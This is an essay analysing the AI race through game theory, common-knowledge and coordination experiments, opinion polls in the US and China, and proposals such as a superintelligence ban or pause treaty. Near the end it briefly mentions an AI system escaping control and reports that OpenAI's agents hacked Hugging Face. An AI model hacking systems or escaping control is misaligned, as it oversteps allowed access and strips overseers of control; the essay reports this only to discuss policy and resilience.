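How much danger a second racer adds depends on whether the loser's system can also cause a catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes it cannot, because the first superintelligence can stop or defeat any later one. The added danger then comes entirely from haste. If instead both countries finish their systems and each has a separate 10% chance of losing control, the combined risk is 19%. Pausing becomes better at 20%, so haste would have to add only a little more risk to make it the better choice. In a reply to a reader, the essay's author agrees that if the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, holding back could be the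 best choice whatever the rival did.

Someone who joins the race because they trust themselves more than their rivals will reject this argument, since they think their joining makes the race safer. They might be right if they are more careful than their rivals and their arrival doesn't make anyone else hurry. But two competitors can't each be more careful than the other, so if both join for this reason, at least one is mistaken.

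### More competitors, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which teams decide how much danger to create. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The less careful that team was, the more likely a disaster is. The model also includes enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who succeeds and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

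The table gives the probability of disaster, worked from their formulas, when enmity is 1 and skill can be anywhere from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's skill | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely because each team is less likely to win if it is careful. Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, halving enmity lowers the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%.

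Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of the teams' skill also makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by skimping on safety. If all the teams know one another's skill, the leader can be careful without risking its lead only when it is well ahead, so the race is most dangerous when it is close.

Both findings have exceptions. If skill matters much more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own skill, adding teams can make the race safer. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's skill than if each knows only its own.

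The teams in this model choose once and can't react to one another. When teams can react, knowledge can have the opposite effect. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can each stop developing AI for good. When the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither needs to fear stopping first, because it knows the other will follow. If the news takes too long to arrive, both may keep going until there is a disaster.

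*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the finding about the number of competitors. It models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies compete, each spends a larger share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe, even if the industry's total resources stay the same.

When there are more than a certain number of companies, each can expect AGI to do it more harm than good. They still race "because other firms are racing," Wioletta Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A company that dropped out would still suffer from any catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Tan's countries reason the same way, but these companies do so only when the market is crowded. Dziuda's co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita thinks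 this could explain why some companies ask for regulation, since rules that bind everyone would relieve the pressure to cut corners.

Gan gets a similar result by assuming that each new company brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed amount. In this model, the risk of catastrophe rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four.

According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources make a catastrophe more likely when many companies compete, but can make it less likely when few do, because those companies can spend more on safety as well as speed. Limiting access to computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in a market with few competitors.

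Another competitor can make the race safer if its aims differ from those of the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project designed to put safety before speed could lead private companies to be more careful. A government project designed to beat China, like the one the congressional commission recommended in 2024, would probably have the opposite effect.

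## What common knowledge adds to shared belief

In an assurance game, each government holds back only if it expects its rival to hold back too. Each therefore has to consider what the other believes about AI, as well as the danger itself. Harris's fourth premise depends on such beliefs, since it applies when "everyone knows that everyone knows that the path is insane". The first step Harris recommends is to create common knowledge of the risks.

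### Private, shared and common knowledge

*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes an apartment building whose residents look through cracks in their curtains and see somebody vandalising the courtyard. Every resident knows about the vandalism, but nobody knows that the others saw it. If they had all been standing in the courtyard, each would also have known that the others knew, and that the others knew that they knew.

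A fact is private knowledge if some people know it, whether or not anyone else does. It is shared knowledge if everyone knows it, and second-level shared knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it. It becomes common knowledge only if these levels continue without end. If every AI researcher admitted in an anonymous survey to being worried, the worry would be shared. It would become common knowledge if someone read out the results at a conference they were all attending.

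The philosopher David Lewis introduced the idea of common knowledge in 1969 to explain conventions such as driving on the right, and the mathematician Robert Aumann gave it an exact definition in 1976. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in the actual situation, in every situation that somebody could mistake for the actual one, in every situation that somebody could mistake for one of those, and so on.

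Aumann also proved that two people who start from the same assumptions and reason correctly must agree on a probability if their estimates are common knowledge, because each would treat the other's estimate as evidence. If the American and Chinese governments met these conditions, one could not keep putting the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% while the other put it at 20%. But real governments start from different assumptions, and the proof doesn't determine which estimate would move further.

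### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which people can know something, know that the others know it, and so on for any number of levels, and still fail to act on it. In a version with two AI companies, both normally do best to keep developing AI. If AI turns out to be dangerous, both do best to pause together, but a company that pauses alone loses more than it would gain from a joint pause.

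Both companies consider the danger unlikely beforehand, and only company A can detect it. When A detects it, A's computer automatically warns B. B's computer automatically confirms the warning, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

If B receives no warning, it assumes there is probably no danger and carries on. Suppose A has detected the danger but gets no reply. Either the warning got lost, which had a 10% chance, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which had a 9% chance (90% of 10%). So there is a 10 in 19 chance, or 53%, that B never got the warning and will carry on. Since A has more to lose than to gain by stopping, it carries on too.

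Next, suppose B has received the warning and confirmed it, but hears nothing more. By the same arithmetic, there is a 53% chance that the confirmation got lost. If it did, A has had no reply and will carry on, so B carries on as well. The argument repeats at every step. After twenty messages, both companies know about the danger, and each knows that the other knows, many levels deep, but neither pauses. A more reliable network doesn't help, because even if only one message in a million gets lost, an unanswered message is still slightly more likely than not to have been lost.

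*Faulty Communication* finds that more than two players can still fail to coordinate if they meet in public but never all at once. A series of summits between pairs of countries might therefore achieve less than one meeting of all of them. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) suggests that two players may be able to coordinate without common knowledge if a mediator informs both in the same way, instead of leaving one to inform the other, and messages seldom fail.

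Real people are much bolder than Rubinstein's players. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) tested this in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* with a game in which two colleagues take different buses to work and always arrive ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time and has to choose between the canteen and the office. If both arrive before 9:00, they do best to meet in the canteen. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go to the office. Meeting in the canteen costs each player at least one cent, and both going to the office costs each at least two cents, but making different choices can cost as much as $9.21.

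Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows that their colleague may arrive at 9:00 and have to go to the office, so the office is the safe choice. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both of them are early, but the colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and chosen the office for safety, so the office is the safe choice at 8:40 too. The same reasoning applies at every earlier time. However early the colleagues arrive, it is not common knowledge that both are early, and the only safe rule is to always go to the office.

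Almost nobody worked this out. Bolander and colleagues gave 680 online participants $10 each and let them play up to ten rounds. Two players who always went to the office, and were sure the other would too, would have kept $9.80 each. Participants kept an average of $2.36, and only 14% of pairs finished all ten rounds with money left. Most people went to the canteen if they arrived before 8:50, and those who arrived by 8:30 were very confident that their colleague would be there. Students taking courses in AI did somewhat better but made the same kind of mistake.

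A lack of common knowledge may therefore not stop two governments from trying to pause together. The greater danger may be that, after a few friendly exchanges, one government thinks they have an understanding when the other doesn't.

### How sure a side has to be

A government can seldom be certain that a rival will pause, so it needs to know how much confidence is enough. The answer follows from the model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In that model, winning is worth *W*, losing is worth −*W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*D*. Whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it with probability *p*.

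Let *r* be the probability that the rival pauses. Compared with pausing, racing has one benefit and one cost:

- Racing improves a side's average payoff by (1 − *p*)*W* whatever the rival does. If the rival pauses, the side has a chance to win *W* instead of getting 0. If the rival races, it has an even chance of winning instead of a certain loss, which is worth just as much.
- Racing adds a danger of *pD*, but only if the rival pauses. If the rival races, the danger exists anyway. The average cost is therefore *rpD*.

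Pausing is at least as good as racing when *rpD* ≥ (1 − *p*)*W*, or *r* ≥ (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*). The table gives this threshold for *r* when *W* = 1 and *D* = 9.

| Risk of losing control | How sure a side has to be that the other will pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so the formula gives an impossible probability of 211%. Just above 10% it is an assurance game, but a small doubt about the rival is enough to make racing the better choice. At 50% a government could pause even if it thought its rival would probably race.

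Suppose a government puts the risk at 12% and thinks its rival is equally likely to pause or race, in which case it will race. A frightening accident could change its mind by raising its estimate of the risk to 20%, even if it learned nothing new about the rival, because a government that sees more danger needs less confidence that its rival will pause. Inspections could also change its mind by making it 85% sure that the rival would pause, even if AI seemed no more dangerous. But assurance about the rival won't change the government's mind if it sees too little danger, and alarm may not either if it is almost certain that its rival will race.

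A worse catastrophe also lowers the threshold. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a government that puts the risk at 5% has to be only 19% sure that its rival won't race. The threshold falls further if a second racer makes a catastrophe more likely.

This also limits Rubinstein's argument. Communication can be less reliable when AI seems more dangerous. In the example, a company that gets no reply can still be 47% sure that its warning arrived. That isn't enough in Rubinstein's game, where a company has to be more than 50% sure because pausing alone loses more than a joint pause gains. But in the model, a company that puts the risk at 20% has to be only 44% sure, so it can pause without waiting for a reply, while a company that puts the risk at 12% can't.

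Shared alarm is more likely to lead to a pause when each side knows that the other is alarmed. Suppose two governments both put the risk at 20%, but each thinks there is only a 30% chance that the other is so worried, and a 70% chance that the other puts the risk at 5% and will race regardless. Neither can then be more than 30% sure that the other will pause. Each would need to be 44% sure before pausing itself, so both race, although both are worried enough to prefer a joint pause.

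Now suppose spies secretly tell each government that the other also puts the risk at 20%. Each now knows that the other is worried, but thinks the other doesn't know that it is worried too. So each still expects the other to race, and races as well. Another secret report would only move the problem up a level. A joint public statement could remove the doubt at every level at once, if both governments believed it.

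People seem to recognize common knowledge without working through each level of who knows what about whom. De Freitas and colleagues showed 57 people cartoons of two security guards in a library where a student spills coffee. In one version the guards can see each other watching, and in another each watches alone from behind a bookshelf. The participants then read a sentence that began like "Sally knows that I'm aware that she realizes" and continued to 18 levels. Nobody could follow it, but 89.5% agreed that it was justified when the guards had watched openly, compared with 17.5% when each had watched alone.

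### Agreement that people hide

People may also be mistaken about one another because they don't say what they think. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's wishes in public because of social pressure. If enough people do this, it can produce pluralistic ignorance, where everyone assumes the others believe something that hardly anyone believes.

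A researcher at a frontier company might think the pace of AI development is reckless but keep working hard and say nothing, for fear of losing influence or a job. Colleagues see only the hard work and conclude that the researcher is content. They keep quiet too, which makes the researcher feel more alone. An official in Washington who doubts that the United States needs to beat China could be in the same position.

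Kuran used this idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell so suddenly in 1989, after decades of little open opposition. In a small example adapted from his, ten researchers all want their company to slow down. One will say so whatever the others do. Two will speak once two others have. The next six will speak once three, four, five, six, seven and eight others have, respectively, and the last will never speak. Only the first researcher objects, so it looks as if only one of the ten wants to slow down.

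Then one of the two researchers who were waiting for two others to object becomes slightly bolder and speaks after only one. That makes two objectors, which is enough for the third researcher to speak. The third objection prompts the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten have spoken, although nobody's opinion of the company has changed. An outsider could not have predicted this, because people who hide their opinions also hide how close they are to expressing them.

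Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested what happens when people learn what others really think. They asked about 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87% said yes, but most underestimated how many of the others in the room agreed. Telling some of the men the true figure raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23% to 32%.

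Publicity can also protect people who speak out. The psychologist Steven Pinker told the podcast Social Science Bites that autocrats fear common knowledge of their failings because no regime has enough firepower to intimidate every citizen. Similarly, a company can dismiss one critic more easily than half its researchers.

Public statements can reveal only opinions that people already hold. If most people at a company want to race, asking them to speak openly will make that obvious and discourage the few who don't. People can also exaggerate their fears. Where worrying about AI is respectable, an executive who feels little concern may still express it in public, and rivals who rely on such statements will overestimate how willing others are to stop.

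### Small groups and large groups

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether common knowledge helps people work together. They paired people online as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit, or try to make hot dogs with the other, with the butcher supplying the sausages and the baker the buns. Working together could pay more, but only if both chose it.

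The conditions differed in how the players learned that working together would pay. Some learned it privately. Others also learned that their partner knew, or that their partner knew that they knew. In the last condition, a loudspeaker announced it to everyone in the imaginary market. According to Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15% tried to work together with only private knowledge, about 50% with shared knowledge and about 85% with common knowledge.

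Players in the canteen game failed to notice that they lacked common knowledge, probably because they had to work out who knew what, whereas Thomas and colleagues told people exactly who knew what. People respond to common knowledge when someone points it out, but are poor at noticing when it is missing.

Common knowledge doesn't always help people coordinate better than shared knowledge does. In *You Better Play 7* (2012), Devetag, Hosni and Sillari had people play thirteen rounds of a game in changing pairs. Each player picked a number from 1 to 7. Both earned the most if both picked 7, but a player who picked a higher number than their partner earned less than if they had picked the same number. After a few rounds, the researchers advised players to pick 7 and varied what they knew about each other's advice. The advice helped even when players didn't know whether their partner knew that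 both had received it. To the researchers' surprise, under some conditions players coordinated more often with second-level shared knowledge than with common knowledge.

In the canteen game and the number-picking game, each player had to worry about only one other person. Larger groups can do much worse. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) put students in groups of 14 to 16 and had each student choose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking. Each student's pay depended on their own choice and the lowest choice in the group. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents (Crawford 1991, *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*).

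The researchers had announced the rules to everyone, and anybody could see that the best outcome was for everyone to choose 7. Yet within ten rounds 72% of the students had gone down to 1, the worst equilibrium. When the researchers made extra effort free, 96% reached 7 by the fifth round. When they restored the cost, 84% were down to 1 within another five rounds, even though the group had just succeeded together.

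Students who played in fixed pairs with the same payoffs did far better, and 90% reached 7 within seven rounds. A simple calculation helps explain the difference. A student choosing between 7 and 1 does better with 7 if the chance that everyone else will choose 7 is more than 50%. In a pair, that depends on only one partner, but in a group of 15, each of the other 14 has to be more than 95% likely to choose 7, if they choose independently. Students who met a different partner each round, and so could not build trust, showed no clear trend.

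The United States and China resemble the fixed pair because they deal with each other continually and each can see some of what the other does. The many companies developing AI are more like the large group, which is another reason for each government to take responsibility for the companies in its own country.

Designing a pause so that one company's refusal didn't ruin it would also help. Van Huyck and colleagues tested another version of the game in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort, so one low choice did little harm. Groups of nine or more then stayed at the median they started with instead of sliding to the bottom. Companies' first choices could therefore be very important under such a pause, because a group that began with restraint would tend to keep it.

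### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Knowing that there is a point beyond which everyone suffers is not enough if nobody knows where that point is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment on this problem in the context of climate change. Players chose how much of their own money to contribute, and the group avoided a disaster only if its total contribution was large enough.

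In a simplified example, ten countries must together cut emissions by 100 units to avert a disaster. Each unit costs the country that cuts it 1, and the disaster would cost every country 50. If the other nine cut 10 units each, the last country does best to cut 10 as well, since falling short would save it at most 10 and cost it 50. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, as in an assurance game.

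Now suppose scientists know only that the required total is between 50 and 150 units, with every value equally likely. Within that range, cutting one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 0.5 to the country that makes the cut but costs it 1. The uncertainty therefore turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by leaving the cuts to others, although everyone would benefit if they all cut 15.

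Barrett and Dannenberg found that players behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Groups usually avoided disaster when they knew the threshold, even if they didn't know how bad the disaster would be. But cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was.

A little uncertainty does less harm. If the countries knew that the required total was between 90 and 110, one more unit would lower the chance of disaster by five percentage points. That reduction is worth 2.5, so the unit would be worth contributing. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether cooperation depends on the amount of uncertainty in this way, and found that it survived below a certain level and failed above it. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*,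 later experiments have confirmed the collapse, but people still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people could lose control of it, and expert opinions differ enormously. That much uncertainty is probably on the wrong side of the dividing line. Until a catastrophe happens, every company can tell itself that each new model is only slightly more capable than its last one, and so only slightly more likely to be the one that escapes.

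Governments could instead agree on an artificial limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training a model. Everyone would know exactly where the limit was, which would make cheating easier to define. But crossing it would not by itself cause a disaster, so the limit would deter nobody unless governments penalized violations.

The AI race differs from the climate change example. Emissions add up, so one country can make up for another's shortfall, but an AI company can't make another company's superintelligence safe, however much restraint it shows. In that respect, the race is closer to the game in which the lowest effort determines everyone's result, and even a known threshold might not be enough for a large group.

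### What has to become common knowledge

On Harris's premise, the race is what Kyle Thomas, lead author on the hot-dog experiment, calls a knowledge problem, in which people would gladly work together if they knew enough about one another's beliefs. Thomas contrasts this with a motivation problem, in which someone has to give something up to benefit somebody else.

A prisoner's dilemma is a motivation problem, and common knowledge by itself does nothing to solve it. With *D* at 9 and the risk at 5%, both governments could publicly agree that a mutual race was insane, and each would still race. Common knowledge would only make each more certain that the other was also tempted to race.

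"Insane" could therefore mean that everyone would be better off if everyone stopped, which is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. It could also mean that racing is so dangerous that a country shouldn't do it even if its rival has stopped. Harris's premise is plausible only if people come to know that the second claim is true.

Even if governments agree about the danger, the race could continue, because everyone racing is also an equilibrium in an assurance game. The students in Van Huyck's experiments all knew which outcome was best, but they slid to the worst one because they weren't confident that everyone else would choose the best. Governments need the same kind of confidence, and their agreement gives them only part of it.

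They could try to supply the rest by promising to pause, but a government planning to race would make the same promise, because it too does better if its rival pauses. Aumann made this point about assurance games in general in 1990. The butcher and the baker had less reason to suspect each other, because a baker who planned to work alone earned the same whatever the butcher did, so he had nothing to gain by misleading him.

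A government's public promise creates common knowledge that the promise was made, but not that the government will keep it. For that reason, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that the hard part of an agreement is verification and assurance.

Public statements can also make the race harder to stop. When Treasury Secretary Bessent told an audience in Washington that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, officials in Beijing could hear it, and Bessent knew they could. If both governments put the risk at 20%, each would need to be only 44% sure that the other would pause in order to pause itself, but a Chinese official who believed Bessent would think the chance of a US pause was close to zero.

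## Who rejects the present course, and what they want instead

Pollsters can test Harris's first premise, that almost nobody wants to go where the AI race leads. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but few want to stop it, and people in China are much more optimistic about AI. Even those who reject the present course want very different things instead.

### Too fast, or unacceptable

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults about the pace of AI's advance. 63% said it was too fast, 19% about right and 2% too slow, while 16% were not sure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, a similar share, 64%, said "too fast", but more people said "about right" (27%) or "too slow" (8%) (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*,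 2026). The three answers in the later poll add up to 99%, so some of the difference probably comes from people who would have told Pew they were unsure.

Someone can think AI is developing too fast without finding its course unacceptable. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 adults, most of whom worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. Yet very few wanted to stop developing it, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A slowdown is compatible with that aim if China slows down too, but otherwise Americans may have to choose between the two.

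The polling firm Bryson Gillette put a question closer to Harris's premise to 2,000 American adults in the week ending 5 October 2025. Its client was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The firm described superhuman AI as far better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, and told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics extreme risks. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% said nobody should until it was confirmed to be controllable and safe. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible, according to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

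Waiting until superhuman AI is safe is an easy choice in a survey, because the alternative sounds like building it while it is still dangerous, so the respondents' predictions are more revealing. About 67% expected companies to develop superhuman AI anyway, and only 23% thought that technical obstacles or the government would prevent it. Most respondents wanted to hold it back and most expected it regardless, which is very close to the situation Harris describes.

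The same respondents supported policies that are hard to combine. Sixty-four percent supported an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe, but even more supported regulating AI like software, and 59% called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Respondents answered a separate question about each policy, so they didn't have to choose between them.

Support for unrestricted development was highest among respondents who worked in AI, at 52%, though this figure is rough because a sample of 2,000 contains few such people. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey covering several countries, similarly found that people with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else did. Both findings fit Katja Grace's worry that those who make the decisions are more willing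 to take the risk.

### What people would give up

People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up, so some polls ask them to weigh safety against the American lead. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten preferred a careful approach to AI and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 most voters chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

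Many of those voters may have thought there was no lead to lose. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found in June that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, and only 12% thought the United States was. In the same survey, 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important, while 22% considered it not too important or not important at all. A lead is also rather abstract, and people might answer differently if restraint meant a smaller pension or a longer wait for a cancer drug.

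They show no sign of boycotting AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of American adults using chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though the wording of the question changed slightly. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, investors pushed them 17% above the offer price. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) points out that buying them makes sense even for an investor who takes the warnings seriously, because the shares may pay off if the warnings are wrong, and money will stop mattering if they are right. One person giving up a chatbot wouldn't slow the race either, but people who won't make a useless sacrifice alone might still accept one that everybody had to make.

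### Opinion in China

Harris guessed that AI developers in China would feel as uneasy as the TED audience if they knew the same facts. But in surveys, Chinese respondents have been much more positive about AI than Americans. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, cites a 2022 survey in which 78% of Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the Chinese figure rose by 9 percentage points over the next three years.

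These questions were about AI in general. Someone who likes AI in hospitals could still object to building a system that nobody can control. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of nine countries, Chinese respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). On average, they agreed more with statements about AI's benefits (5.24) than with statements about its risks (4.56), but they agreed even more that machines must never decide over life and death without human control (5.49).

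Many Chinese researchers may doubt that superintelligence is coming, rather than reject it. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees who knew the Chinese field described widespread scepticism that AI could rapidly improve itself. One professor from China said of the country's AI companies, "They just want to use AI to make some money." People who don't expect superintelligence have little reason to be alarmed by the race to it, or to accept burdensome limits on it. However, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who warn of human extinction.

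Public support for an international agreement is also weaker in the two countries that need it most. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules for AI to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. When Fox News (2026) asked American voters in May whether to coordinate AI rules with other countries, 51% said yes and 49% wanted the United States to act independently.

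### People who would keep going

Some people accept the risks of the present course because they expect AI to save lives. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the 8 billion people alive today. If we count only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points.

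The more someone thinks a year of safety research would achieve, the more reason they have to want the delay. Less is also lost by waiting if less powerful AI can find many of the same cures. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, counts delayed benefits as a real loss but still wants governments to be able to slow AI down. He argues that people who rule out a slowdown have no plan for a situation in which humanity needs one to survive.

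Others think losing would be worse than racing. In July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post, President Trump said of the AI race that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win. Period." Like Bessent's argument, this view counts only against slowing down alone. It contradicts Harris's premise only if those who hold it would also prefer the race to an agreement that China kept.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast it transforms society. Many heads of AI companies disagree, because they expect superintelligence to overcome this limit. Kapoor and colleagues argue that some of the industry's fiercest critics share this expectation and therefore concentrate on slowing the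 models' development.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. The researchers want to find out how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. To manage AI's risks, they want society to become resilient enough to withstand accidents and attacks that safety training fails to prevent. They accept that slowing down can give people more time, but they object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake.

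*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make hospitals slow to adopt new models. But an AI system that escapes doesn't need anyone to adopt it. For example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without either company having to reorganise first. Better security might have stopped them, which supports the case for resilience, but defenders would have to improve as quickly as the systems attacking them.

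This view could also fail if something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, as Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?*. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced in their tests. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly.

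If they are right, the race could either ease or intensify. A country that builds superintelligence first would need years to make full use of it, so countries would gain less by winning and lose less by holding back. But governments that expect slow, manageable change will also see less danger in racing.

### When both sides want a deal but not the same one

A large majority against the present course can split once someone proposes a replacement. Voters in Fox News' December poll overwhelmingly wanted caution but disagreed about who should oversee AI: 28% favored the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

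Governments that want to end the race also have trouble agreeing on how to do it. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops, but would each rather go to the other's favourite together than to their own alone. Suppose the United States wants an agreement that slows both countries but preserves its lead, while China wants equal limits. Both would still be better off with either agreement than with none.

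| | China backs a US lead | China backs equal limits |
|---|---|---|
| **US backs a US lead** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **US backs equal limits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both agreements are equilibria, but the two countries disagree about which is better, whereas Swedish drivers all did better driving on the right. Even if everyone knows that the race is insane, they can't tell from that which deal to accept.

The United States does better to insist on its own plan if it sees more than a 25% chance that China will give way, and the same is true for China. If each sees a 50% chance that the other will give way, both insist and the race continues, even though each would prefer the other's plan to no agreement.

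In 1998 the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that this problem gets worse the longer an agreement is likely to last. Suppose a deal runs until a fixed date and is worth 3 units a year to the country that gets its way and 1 unit a year to the other. A country can accept the worse terms now, or hold out for a year, getting nothing, and then accept them if its rival hasn't given way. If the deal expires two years from now, holding out is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 50% likely to give way during that year, but if it expires twenty years from now, a 3% chance is enough.

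Countries that expect a long future together are more likely to keep an agreement, but Fearon argues that they also bargain harder over its terms. A permanent settlement of the AI race could be the hardest kind to negotiate, since each country might have to live with bad terms forever.

Each country may also think that waiting will improve its position. American officials can point to a lead that has grown since the summer, and Chinese officials can hope to make enough advanced chips to close it. Both can hold out even though they can't both be right. The danger of racing during the talks should make them more willing to compromise. If they could bind themselves to the result, they could even choose between the two plans by tossing a coin, which would be worth 2 to each on average.

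### Who gains and who loses

The main proposals for replacing the present course would distribute gains and losses very differently.

| Proposal | What would change | Who gains most | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence until shown safe | Nobody could build superintelligence, but work on weaker AI could continue | People who fear loss of control, and countries likely to lose the race | Companies whose value depends on building it, and people who need its benefits soon |
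| Pause by treaty | Nobody could develop more capable models | Safety researchers, and countries that need time to make chips | Frontier companies, and the country that gives up using its lead |
| Pacing that keeps the US lead | American companies would slow down, but only while they stayed ahead | The United States, which would get some time for safety and remain first | China, which would remain second |
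| Joint international project | Countries would build the most advanced AI together | Countries that are behind | The leading companies, which would have to share their methods |
| Harris's narrow path | Anyone with power over AI would be responsible for its effects | People whom AI might harm | Developers who would have to pay for that harm |

The best-known call for a ban on building superintelligence is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement's declared aim is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. More than 71,000 people have signed it. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton,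 Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

Such different people could agree partly because the statement is so short. It leaves open who would impose the ban, how they would enforce it, and how much consensus would be enough to lift it. Someone who thinks superintelligence can never be safe and someone who expects to build it in ten years can both sign, but they would disagree about lifting the ban. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, objected that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China." The objection doesn't apply to a ban that China joined, which would protect each country from the other's superintelligence.

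A pause by treaty would also stop work on models well short of superintelligence, so it would leave a wider margin of safety but give up more of AI's benefits. It might or might not favour the leader, depending on what it covered. If it stopped training but not the construction of chip factories, China could use the time to overcome its main weakness. Carlsmith also warns that research on better algorithms is much harder to monitor than large collections of chips. As algorithms improved, a country could do more with any computing power it had hidden, so the pause would become less secure the longer it lasted.

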